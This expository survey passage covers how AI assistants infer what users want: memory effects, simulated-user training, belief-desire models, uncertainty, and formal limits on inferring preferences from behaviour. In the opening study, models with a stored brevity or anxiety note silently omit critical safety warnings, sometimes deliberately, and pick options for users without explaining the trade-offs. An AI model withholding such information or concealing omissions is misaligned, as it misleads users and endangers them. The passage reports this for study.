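A true statement in memory can also do harm if the assistant applies it to questions the user wasn't thinking of. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday questions. Each question comes with saved facts about the user that create a risk the question doesn't mention. In one, a person with a portable gasoline generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer warns about carbon monoxide.

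Cahyono kept the question and the facts the same and changed what else the assistant remembered. In one condition, its memory contained the line "Prefers short, simple answers", as if the user had said so earlier. In another, it contained notes the assistant had written itself after an unrelated chat in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Two other language models checked the answers for missing items, and an item counted as missing only if both agreed.

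Share of answers missing at least one critical item:

| Model | Neutral memory | Preference the user stated | Trait the model inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 14% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 9% |

Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers with the stated preference gave no sign that anything was missing, as did 75% to 94% of those with the inferred trait.

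The evidence on inferred traits is weaker than it looks in the table. The increase for GPT-6 Luna could be due to chance. Cahyono also compared the notes with notes from the same chat without the remark about anxiety, and only DeepSeek showed a clear increase in that comparison. Part of the effect seems to come from having had an earlier conversation at all.

Answers missed more critical items mostly because they were shorter. Across the models and several kinds of memory, answers missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often when the assistant remembered something about the user's preferences or traits. Compared with answers of the same length without such a memory, the difference was only 3 points. Short answers can still include warnings, as when Gemini, given the stated preference, answered the generator question in 23 words and kept the advice to place the generator well away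 from the house. Some omissions were also deliberate. When the memory described an anxious user, DeepSeek decided in 61% to 78% of its written reasoning to leave something out because of who was asking, compared with 1% when it didn't.

The stated preference for brevity also led models to choose for users. In 20 of the scenarios, such as choosing between term and whole life insurance, the right answer depends on the user's priorities. With neutral memory, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the brevity preference stored, Gemini did so in 38% of answers, DeepSeek in 33%, Claude Haiku in 15%, GLM in 10% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%.

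In the condition where the user states a preference for short answers, the user model correctly records that preference, but the assistant mistakes it for a preference about what the user wants to know. Someone who asks a friend to be brief still expects to be told about a carbon monoxide danger.

Cahyono tested two remedies in a harder condition, where the memory described an anxious user who likes brevity and the user also asked for a simple answer. The first remedy instructed the model never to leave out important information and to disclose when it left out details. This made most omissions visible but restored only some of the missing content. The share of answers missing a critical item fell from 68% to 58% for Gemini and from 47% to 31% for DeepSeek. In the second remedy, the model first listed the points the user must know, without seeing the profile, and then wrote a simple answer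 that included them. This reduced the share to 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek.

Nobody has shown that these omissions lead people to make worse decisions. When a language model was used in place of the reader to plan what to do next, its plans were hardly worse, perhaps because it already had information about things like carbon monoxide. No experts had checked the scenarios. Assistants can also mistake text from third parties, such as a web page they summarise, for the user's preferences and save it to memory.

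### Learning from simulated people

A new assistant knows nothing about its user, and she may switch it off because of its early mistakes. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by training their assistant on simulated people before it interacted with a real one.

They drew 1,000 adults from a synthetic dataset that reflects US census statistics. For each, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities. At moments when an assistant might step in, it proposed some help. The simulated person judged the proposal, explained the judgement and described a better response. This produced about 100,000 training examples, which the researchers sorted by five dimensions of preference:

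- when interruptions are welcome
- which areas of life matter most, such as saving energy over convenience
- how much control the person keeps, as in "always ask before purchases over $50"
- the tone and detail of messages
- how the assistant should adapt to different places and activities

The researchers trained a language model small enough for a phone to recognise which dimensions matter in a situation and to write a suitable response. Adapting it to one person doesn't require retraining. Instead, the assistant adjusts the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each dimension *k*, it averages the activations for the user's descriptions of what she wanted and subtracts the average for responses she rejected or ignored:

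v_k = average(wanted) − average(rejected)

When the model next writes a response, the assistant adds these differences to its activations *h*:

h′ = h + Σ α_k × v_k

The strength of the shift, α_k, grows when the user keeps complaining about the same dimension and fades when she stops. If she repeatedly objects to long messages, for example, the shift towards shorter ones gets stronger, but their timing can stay the same.

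In simulation, the untrained model's decisions about when to speak matched the simulated person's 14% of the time. Training on good responses alone raised this to 39%, and training on the five dimensions as well raised it to 82%. Individual adaptation raised it to 88%, but this last improvement was not statistically significant in situations absent from the training data.

More worryingly, the assistant did much worse when the researchers changed the model that played the users. It matched GPT-4.1's simulated people 88% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4's only 55% of the time and Llama 3.1's 40%. The swap should have mattered much less if all three models imitated people well, so part of what the assistant learned was evidently how GPT-4.1 plays people. Increasing the number of simulated people from 10 to 100 improved the assistant, but a further increase to 1,000 did not.

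Xuan and colleagues also showed 34 real people pairs of responses to everyday situations, and they preferred the personalised response 62% of the time. But the researchers had personalised these responses for simulated people, so the result is better evidence that the timing and tone were sensible than that the assistant knew what a particular participant wanted. In a second study, participants rated ten interactions with an assistant. Those whose assistant adapted to their feedback reported more trust, comfort and satisfaction than those whose assistant stayed the same, but the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

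Adding more simulated users would not remove their limits. Real people hesitate, get distracted and ignore suggestions without saying why. A woman who ignores a reminder may not want it, may be carrying shopping or may not have seen it, but Xuan and colleagues' assistant treats all three as rejection. Simulated users also have no preferences beyond what the model wrote, so there is no further fact for the assistant to get wrong. A real person may say she hates reminders at breakfast but rely on them every morning, and her behaviour is then evidence against her statement. Xuan and colleagues add that many real people don't yet know how they want such assistants to behave, so data from them may not show stable preferences either.

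Simulation is more useful for testing whether an assistant can pick up on an unstated preference, because the researcher knows what the preference is. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user one of 31 preferences about how an agent should behave, such as how often it should ask for confirmation. The user had to convey the preference through the conversation without naming it. Language-model judges rated the experience 4% to 12% higher, depending on the model, when agents adapted to the preference.

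### Modelling desires explicitly

Coco's notes can mix goals, habits and opinions in any combination. Other designers store what a person believes separately from what she wants, which should help explain why she does something. These designs follow the belief-desire-intention model, which comes from philosophy and psychology. In this model, a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it's raining, wants to stay dry and intends to use the umbrella.

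In *Satori*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the belief-desire-intention model in an assistant for an augmented-reality headset, which overlays instructions on what the wearer sees. Satori represents the wearer's beliefs by the room, the objects in it and the steps she has completed, though the researchers say they can't model beliefs precisely. A language model uses the camera images to identify her desire, which is her overall task, such as making coffee. It also predicts her intention, which is her next step, such as grinding the beans, and rules out steps that need objects she doesn't have.

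In early tests, Satori named the task correctly 85% of the time, so the researchers made it ask for confirmation before giving any instructions. In the final evaluation, it named every task correctly on two sets of recordings. It predicted the next step correctly 78% of the time on one set and 63% on the other. It also correctly answered 67% of a set of questions about scenes and people's beliefs.

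Sixteen people made coffee, arranged flowers, cleaned a room and connected a games console with help from Satori and from a second system. Professional designers wrote the second system's instructions, and a hidden operator triggered them at the right moments. Participants rated the two systems about equally on most questions, and Satori slightly higher on how well the guidance reflected their intentions (6.48 against 5.95 out of 7). When Satori got a step wrong, some participants carried on by themselves and waited for it to reach the same step instead of pressing "No", so it didn't receive the correction.

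The "desires" that Satori labels are closer to goals, because its cameras can show that someone is making coffee but not why. The reason doesn't matter for explaining how to fold a filter, but it would matter to an assistant that had to decide what to make.

In *From Strangers to Assistants*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to infer the reasons behind a choice. Their household agent, FAMER, helps a simulated resident in a simulated home. For an afternoon snack, the resident has five attributes, including hunger, thirst and a sweet tooth, each set to one of three levels. A language model uses these levels to choose two or four items for the resident to want from a list of ten. The resident then gives FAMER hints, such as wanting "something sweet and crunchy", without naming the items at first.

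FAMER stores the items the resident has confirmed separately from its inferences about the underlying attributes. Before each question, it reviews the information it already has so that it asks only about what is missing. The attributes stay the same over three visits, so FAMER can use what it learned on one visit in the next. Each correct item adds to its score and each wrong one subtracts half as much, with a maximum score of 1. FAMER scored 1 on nearly every visit, and clearly less when the researchers removed either the reasoning about desires or the review before each question.

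These near-perfect scores come from a simulation in which five attributes and a short list of snacks account for everything a person wants. GPT-4o also powered both the resident and the agent, so the hints and the guesses probably relied on similar associations. A real resident might mean something different by "refreshing", or might want the cake for a reason outside the five attributes, such as that her sister baked it.

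### Different reasons for being unsure

FAMER asks the resident when it is uncertain, which works because its resident always has a definite answer. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that assistants should first work out why they are unsure, since the best response depends on the reason. They sketch future systems and report no experiments.

Suppose a home assistant estimates a 50% chance that a woman wants the blinds closed. If it has just arrived in her home, that estimate may be based entirely on other households, so it should ask a general question, such as whether she usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches her desk. If it already knows that she closes them for screen work and leaves them open otherwise, but can't tell what she's doing, it should ask whether she's working on the screen. If a light sensor is giving unreliable readings, the assistant should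 wait for another reading instead of bothering her.

She may also have no fixed preference. If the assistant has seen her close the blinds half the time for a year in what look like the same conditions, asking her again would reveal what she wants today but wouldn't help it predict what she will want tomorrow. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant could then stop looking for a single right answer and either alternate between the options or choose whichever is easier to reverse. It should ask only if a mistake would have serious consequences.

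The amount of evidence behind the probability can help separate these cases, which the probability alone can't do. If she closed the blinds on half of *n* occasions, the standard error of that 50% is roughly √(0.25 ÷ *n*). After 4 occasions it is 25 percentage points, so her true rate could easily be 30% or 70%. After 400 it is 2.5 points, and the assistant can be fairly sure that she closes them about half the time. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data would reduce and "aleatoric" for the variation that remains.

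But a preference can look random because the assistant isn't recording what it depends on. If the woman closes the blinds whenever she has a headache, and the assistant has no data on her headaches, its prediction will still be at 50% after a thousand observations. An and colleagues recognise that people may decide on grounds an assistant can't observe. They suggest gathering information only for as long as it improves the predictions. This would spare her many pointless questions, though the assistant might also stop before it detects the headaches.

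## Why can the same behaviour fit opposite desires?

An assistant with no data on a woman's headaches can't work out why she closes the blinds. Even a complete record of her behaviour would not reveal everything she wants, because very different desires, including opposite ones, can produce the same behaviour.

### Desires and beliefs

Søraker and Brey argue that a device that infers desires from natural behaviour relies on behaviourism, here the view that observers can reliably infer desires from behaviour alone. Most psychologists and philosophers of mind reject this view, because people act on combinations of desires and beliefs. A woman who wants coffee will take the cup in front of her only if she believes it contains coffee, doesn't think somebody has poisoned it and isn't afraid of burning herself. If any of these conditions changes, she may leave the cup alone even though she wants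 coffee just as much.

Inferring a desire from an action is unreliable because different desires can lead to the same action. Someone who picks up a cup of coffee may want the cup itself, or want to keep it away from a child. She may even dislike coffee, and take the cup because she wants tea and believes it contains tea. A device that sees her reach for the cup and concludes that she wants coffee would then have concluded the opposite of the truth.

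This is a strong objection to a device that links each behaviour to one desire. It is weaker against a system that uses Bayes' rule, because the system can include beliefs in its hypotheses and revise their probabilities as it observes more behaviour. If she takes a sip and grimaces, the system can raise the probability that she was expecting tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a harder case. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She can fold, or she can call and the better hand takes the money. If she wants the money, she should call, because Bob is unlikely to have those cards. But she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In that case she should also call if his confident play convinces her that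 he has the two cards. Her call therefore fits two desires that are exact opposites in this hand.

An observer could watch another hand, in which Alice already knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she is sure to win, this suggests that she wants the money, but only if we assume she acts in ways that get her what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how much an observer can infer without any such assumption.

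### Any desire fits any behaviour

Three mathematical objects can describe a person. Her policy, π, specifies what she would do in every situation, including ones that have never come up. Her reward function, R, scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1. Her planner, p, is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all her reasoning, biases and bad habits. The pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p produces her policy when given R, written p(R) = π.

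Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds to each action. Further watching would add nothing, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do. The observer still has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

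The converse half of the theorem is true by definition: any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Her behaviour therefore rules out planners that could never produce it, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

The proof may look like a trick, because its planner ignores what the person wants. But people do sometimes act from pure habit, and an observer who wants to exclude this explanation needs a reason that goes beyond the behaviour. The same gap appears in Bayes' rule, which needs the probability of the behaviour given each desire. To calculate that, the system has to average over the planners she might have:

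P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

This cannot be calculated without a probability for each planner, P(p). The kitchen robot could infer that a woman wanted tea only because its designer had supplied the likelihoods, which include an assumption about how people act on their desires. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

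### A smoker who keeps failing to quit

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting it. Suppose such a woman plans her week on Sunday evenings and throws her cigarettes away. On Monday morning she buys another packet, and she then smokes every morning until the following Sunday. At least four pairs of planner and reward function fit this routine:

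| Smoker | What she wants | How she acts on it | How an assistant would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for everything she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward | Bring cigarettes on Monday and bin them on Sunday |
| Anti-rational | −1 for everything she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Stop her from doing either |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows her routine whatever she wants | Do nothing, since nothing matters to her |
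| Weak-willed | Good health more than cigarettes | Gives too much weight to what she can have now | Get her through Monday without a cigarette |

The rational smoker likes smoking in the mornings and throwing cigarettes away on Sundays. The anti-rational smoker hates both and reliably does what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs of reward function and planner degenerate. Anyone can construct them mechanically for any policy by copying the person's behaviour into either the reward function or the planner. Most people would recognise only the weak-willed pair as a description of a smoker, but it doesn't fit her behaviour any better than the others.

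A system that assumes noisy rationality treats all mistakes as random, so it can't consider the weak-willed pair. Suppose it sets β, the reliability of her choices, to 1 and considers two hypotheses, that smoking is worth 1 more to her than not smoking and that it is worth 1 less. A choice in favour of smoking then has a probability of 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so each such choice multiplies the odds that she wants to smoke by about 2.7. Each choice against smoking divides the odds by the same amount.

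Every week the system observes seven mornings of smoking and one Sunday evening of quitting, which multiply the odds that she wants to smoke by about 400. Even if it starts with a 99% probability that she wants to quit, after one week it assigns an 80% probability to her wanting to smoke, and after two weeks more than 99.9%. It treats her Sunday evenings, the only times she acts on her wish to quit, as random slips. Another year of observations would push the probability even higher. If the designer lets the value of smoking vary with the time of the week, the system arrives at the rational pair instead and infers that she likes throwing cigarettes away on Sundays.

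Such a system may predict her behaviour very well, so testing its predictions would not expose the mistake. Observing her in new situations would not eliminate the degenerate pairs either. If she turns down a cigarette at a wedding, her refusal fits both a rational smoker who likes refusing cigarettes at weddings and an indifferent smoker whose routine includes refusing them.

### How badly an assistant could do

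Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the reward a person would get from the best possible assistance minus the reward she actually gets. They use a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Suppose the assistant has one decision to make, whether to order the smoker more cigarettes. One option is worth 1 to her and the other −1, so choosing the wrong one gives a regret of 2. If the assistant always orders them or never does, it risks that full regret, because she may prefer the other option. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever option she prefers, which is half the maximum, and no strategy can guarantee less.

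The bound holds whatever the assistant does. The largest possible regret is the gap between the best and worst behaviour under some reward function. If the assistant's behaviour scores in the lower half of that range, its regret is at least half the maximum. If it scores in the upper half, the same is true when the person wants the exact opposite. The bound depends on treating each reward function and its opposite as equally possible. It describes the worst case, and an assistant that is entitled to rule out some reward functions may do much better.

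### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem when they draw a curve through a set of points, because infinitely many curves fit. They usually choose a simple one, following Occam's razor. Simplicity might seem to help here too, because "she is weak-willed" sounds much simpler than "she enjoys throwing cigarettes away on Sundays".

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy. A program that outputs the pair therefore needs only a short extra instruction to output the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few short lines, such as "return 1 if this is what she does, and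 0 if not", so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

Every pair of planner and reward function has an opposite that is about equally simple. For the weak-willed smoker, the opposite pair has a reward function that makes her want bad health and a planner that flips the sign of every reward before using it. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same. The program for the reversed pair is only a few characters longer, so we can't distinguish a person's desires from their exact opposites by preferring the simpler program.

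The first theorem and the compatibility of the degenerate pairs have complete proofs. The complexity results have proofs too, but they apply only to programming languages in which the extra lines are short. They would not apply to a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann call the languages that qualify "reasonable", but they acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory general definition of the term, so they describe their general statements about reasonable languages as semi-formal.

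Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main argument is that a full account of a person's biases would have to specify how strong each one is in every situation. In one experiment, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for this particular person. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating desires from mistakes without finding one. These arguments are suggestive, but Occam's razor would fail even if the explanations were equally simple, because simplicity would give no reason to prefer the sensible one.

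Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the indifferent pair, because following a routine is quick. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow hybrids, such as one that describes a smoker as acting by rote on weekdays and doing exactly what she likes at weekends.

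### What comparisons leave out

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner. Two papers from 2026 make stronger assumptions about how people choose and still find that very different desires fit the same choices.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds two things to the Bradley-Terry model of choices between pairs. One is the person's attention, meaning how strongly the real difference in value affects her choice. The other is her default, a tendency to pick one option regardless of its value, perhaps because it comes first on the menu:

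log-odds of choosing tea = default + attention × (value of tea − value of coffee)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and a value of 1 corresponds to choosing tea about 73% of the time. Very different people can produce that figure:

| Value of tea minus value of coffee | Attention | Default towards tea | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
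| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The person in the last row prefers coffee but usually picks tea. Xing proves that any set of values and any levels of attention can fit the same choices, given the right set of defaults. If the designer can rule out defaults, the designer can tell from her choices which of the two drinks she values more, but not by how much.

An even split between two options is especially ambiguous. Someone may pick each of two phone contracts half the time because the two are equally good for her, or because the difference that matters to her is in a clause she hasn't read. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as near-indifference.

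A Bradley-Terry model can also get the order of preferences wrong when people's attention varies between pairs of options. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is the easiest to notice. A wins both its comparisons, but a model fitted to the same number of choices from each pair ranks B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

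Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this, because the percentages stay the same. If people are a tenth as attentive, the system needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to establish which option they value more, even when it knows how attentive they are and they have no defaults.

Xing looked for signs of the problem in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI responses is better. In about 15,000 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation was circular, meaning that no single set of scores could explain it, as when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% (p = 0.008). This doesn't prove that limited attention was responsible, because the votes came from many people with different questions, which can also create circular patterns.

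### Watching someone who is still learning

People often don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which genres she enjoys. The paper starts by assuming she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss from not always picking her best option shrinks towards zero over time. This assumption rules out the anti-rational smoker and anyone else who keeps choosing badly.

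The system can then learn her favourite by predicting that she most wants whatever she chose last, and its total loss will be at most slightly greater than hers. But it can't learn how much she values anything else. Suppose she watches only thrillers. She may love thrillers and get nothing from other films, or she may like all genres equally and have no reason to switch. Both are consistent with no-regret learning, so whatever the system predicts, it will be substantially wrong in one of these cases, and it will stay wrong however many thrillers she watches. The error matters as soon as the thrillers run out and the system has to suggest something else.

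Abdel Sadek and colleagues can infer more by assuming that she becomes noisily rational as she learns. She then keeps watching other genres occasionally, and the more she likes a genre, the more often she watches it. Given enough time and the correct value of β, a system can estimate all her values from how often she chooses each genre. But the extra information comes from the assumption that her lapses reflect her values. If she watches documentaries twice a month because her flatmate picks them, the system will still infer that she mildly likes documentaries.

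### Modelling the weakness

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend inferring desires with the help of what they call normative assumptions. These are premises about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. Most practical methods already include some of these assumptions.

Evans and colleagues give the planner a bias called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that. In its simplest form, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + *d*, where *d* is the delay in days. She will therefore take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

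The same formula can explain the smoker's behaviour. Suppose a cigarette is worth 4 to her as soon as she smokes it, and the easier breathing she would have three hours later if she didn't smoke it is worth 10. On Sunday evening, ten hours before she would smoke, the cigarette is worth 4 ÷ 11, or 0.36, and the easier breathing is worth 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71, so she throws the packet away. On Monday morning in the shop, the cigarette is worth the full 4 and the easier breathing is worth 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5, so she buys another packet. A system that includes this planner among its hypotheses can conclude that she values her health more than smoking, although she nearly always chooses to smoke.

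Evans and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated diner who walks through a grid of streets to a vegetarian café or one of two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive diner takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated diner foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In one test, the diner ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long way to the café on a third. A model that assumed no bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise, while their model, which allowed for the bias, gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café.

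Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the diner preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Another experiment provides clearer support. In it, 120 people saw the diner choose the café twice, then rated explanations for a later trip. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

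Not knowing what someone believes also makes it harder to infer what they want. The long route to the café also passes a noodle shop. When participants knew nothing about the diner's beliefs or past choices, some thought he had been heading for noodles and had found the shop closed. The model allows for such false beliefs, but then several explanations fit the same route, and it takes more evidence to tell them apart.

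This method makes the normative assumption that discounting is a mistake and that the values before discounting are what the person really wants. The mathematics doesn't require this, and someone could equally well describe the smoker as a woman who likes cigarettes and has a weekly attack of guilt. The designer also has to list the possible biases in advance, and the model will treat any bias missing from the list as noise or desire.

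### Watching in different surroundings

Economists have studied a related problem for decades. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that a reward function equal to the logarithm of how often a person takes each action always fits her behaviour perfectly. This reward function, which is close to the rational smoker's, mixes up what she wants with how her surroundings work, so it may make bad predictions when those surroundings change.

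Changing the surroundings can therefore help separate the two. If the smoker's usual shop stops selling cigarettes and she starts walking to another, she probably wasn't going to the first one for the newspaper. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021, according to Rawat and Rust, that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their whole reward function, apart from a constant added to every value.

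But the proof assumes that she is noisily rational in both environments. Economists usually also assume that she has "rational expectations", meaning that her beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities. That fixes her beliefs, so her behaviour can reveal her desires. Anderson and colleagues did the reverse. They assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. In both cases, researchers have to assume either the beliefs or the desires in order to infer the other.

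Economists who observe people in only one environment often assume they know the value of one action in each situation, such as 0 for buying nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If buying nothing leaves the smoker anxious all morning, the estimated values will be wrong even though the model fits her purchases perfectly. Rawat and Rust also note that relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of people who aren't fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to these people, and it still holds when they are observed in new environments, because a planner that ignores desires can specify a routine for each one.

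### Asking her

Asking the smoker whether she wants to quit helps a great deal in practice, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms her answer is one more action in her policy. An anti-rational smoker who wanted to smoke would say that she wanted to quit. To use her answer, the system needs the normative assumption that what people say about their desires is usually true, at least when they have no reason to lie.

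Few people would object to this assumption, but it doesn't specify which statements to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change even with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. The smoker may say on Sunday that she wants to quit and on Monday that she enjoys smoking and wants to be left alone. Researchers can run experiments to compare answers with clicks as evidence of what people want, but they must first choose a standard for judging which inferences are correct.

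Even a trustworthy statement of what a user wants doesn't give an assistant permission to act on it. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) argue that an assistant drawing on a person's diaries and messages must not treat a diary sentence such as "I should agree" as consent, or hold her to an old preference merely because it can verify that she once expressed it.

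### Looking inside, and asking everyone else

Another approach is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading the program that Alice follows at the poker table. If it uses the cards to estimate her chance of winning and calls when that chance is above 50%, she wants the money. If it uses Bob's behaviour to estimate the chance and calls when it is below 50%, she wants Bob to win. Anyone who can read the two programs can tell them apart, even when both produce the same call.

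This works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning. A program's labels could be misleading, and a human brain doesn't have any. Researchers would need a further assumption about which brain activity represents a desire and which a belief, and they couldn't test it against behaviour alone, because the same behaviour can fit opposite desires.

People do understand each other without reading brains. Most people who know the smoker would agree that she wants to quit and is struggling, and hardly any would say that she loves throwing cigarettes away. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. They propose that machines get such assumptions from people's agreement about when others are being irrational.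 Evans and colleagues in effect did this when they judged their model by whether it matched people's inferences about the diner, though they also called for research into other standards.

This assumes that when people agree that something is a mistake, it is one. The assumption is most plausible for familiar cases such as smoking. People agree less about unfamiliar ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A machine trained on such judgements would learn something about the culture and opinions of the people who made them, and apply it to everyone it helped.

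## Are actions or answers better evidence of what people want?

Designers can't identify a desire from behaviour without extra assumptions, so they have to decide which evidence to trust and what to assume about it. They can use revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, or stated preferences, which people report when asked. Clicks are far more plentiful than survey answers, so most feeds rely on revealed preferences.

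### A pantry full of Doritos

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders food to match. Its maker only wants her to like it enough to buy another or tell her friends. The pantry reliably restocks milk, and it orders samples of foods she had never heard of and turns out to enjoy. But she can't stop eating Doritos once they are in front of her, and she used to manage this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that she finishes every bag, so it orders larger bags, then more of them, until she is eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

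The pantry's predictions are correct, since she eats all the Doritos it orders. But it was meant to satisfy her, and its data don't include mental states such as satisfaction. Kleinberg et al. call recovering a mental state from recorded behaviour an inversion problem. They argue that designers often mistake it for a prediction problem, which more data would solve.

More data can make things worse. Suppose the owner eats six of every ten apples in the pantry and is glad she ate them all. She eats nine of every ten bags of Doritos and regrets six of the nine. At first, the pantry has too little data to predict which snack she is more likely to eat, so it orders ten of each. She eats 15 snacks and is glad of 9. A month later, it correctly predicts that she will eat more of the Doritos and orders 20 bags. She eats 18 and is glad of 6. The pantry got better at predicting what she would eat, but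 it used those predictions to choose the food she finds hardest to resist.

Kleinberg et al. compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander who knows how long each ping took to return can't tell how far away anything is without also knowing the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Clicks also need a model to be useful, but they seem to make sense without one, so designers easily forget that they are using one. The comparison makes psychological models seem a little more reliable than they are, because engineers can check sonar against a distance they have measured some other way, and nobody has a similar check for wants.

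Besides giving in to temptation, people explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they would enjoy variety. A system that learns from those choices keeps sending them to the same few websites. Systems can also learn experts' mistakes. Developers usually use radiologists' diagnoses to train software that reads X-rays, but radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Software that predicted their diagnoses perfectly would also reproduce the errors they make when tired.

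### A user in two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of a similar conflict in someone using a feed. They assume the platform aims only to make her happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading her, not from greed. The platform observes how long she stays but not how much she benefits.

The user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Four numbers determine what happens when she opens the feed:

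- *v*, the average value of each item to her reflective side while it is still interested
- *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead
- *q*, the span, which is the probability after each item that her reflective side still wants more
- *p*, the moreishness, which is the probability that an item draws her impulsive side straight on to the next

On average, her reflective side wants 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) items. After that she gets nothing from the feed, but her impulsive side keeps her there for another *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) items on average, each of which takes time worth *W*. This gives two formulas:

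session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

A user decides on reflection whether to open the feed at all. She knows how she behaves on impulse, and she stays away if she expects the net benefit to be negative.

Suppose each video is worth 3 to her, her time is worth 1 per video and the span is 0.8, so that she wants five videos. If the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else, the averages are:

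| Moreishness | Videos per session | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

When moreishness is 0.9, the user watches nearly three times as many videos as she wants and gets almost no net benefit from the visit. At 0.92, a visit would leave her worse off by 1.5, so she stops coming. The platform's engineers see engagement climb and then drop to zero, with no warning in the session data. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. The model would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

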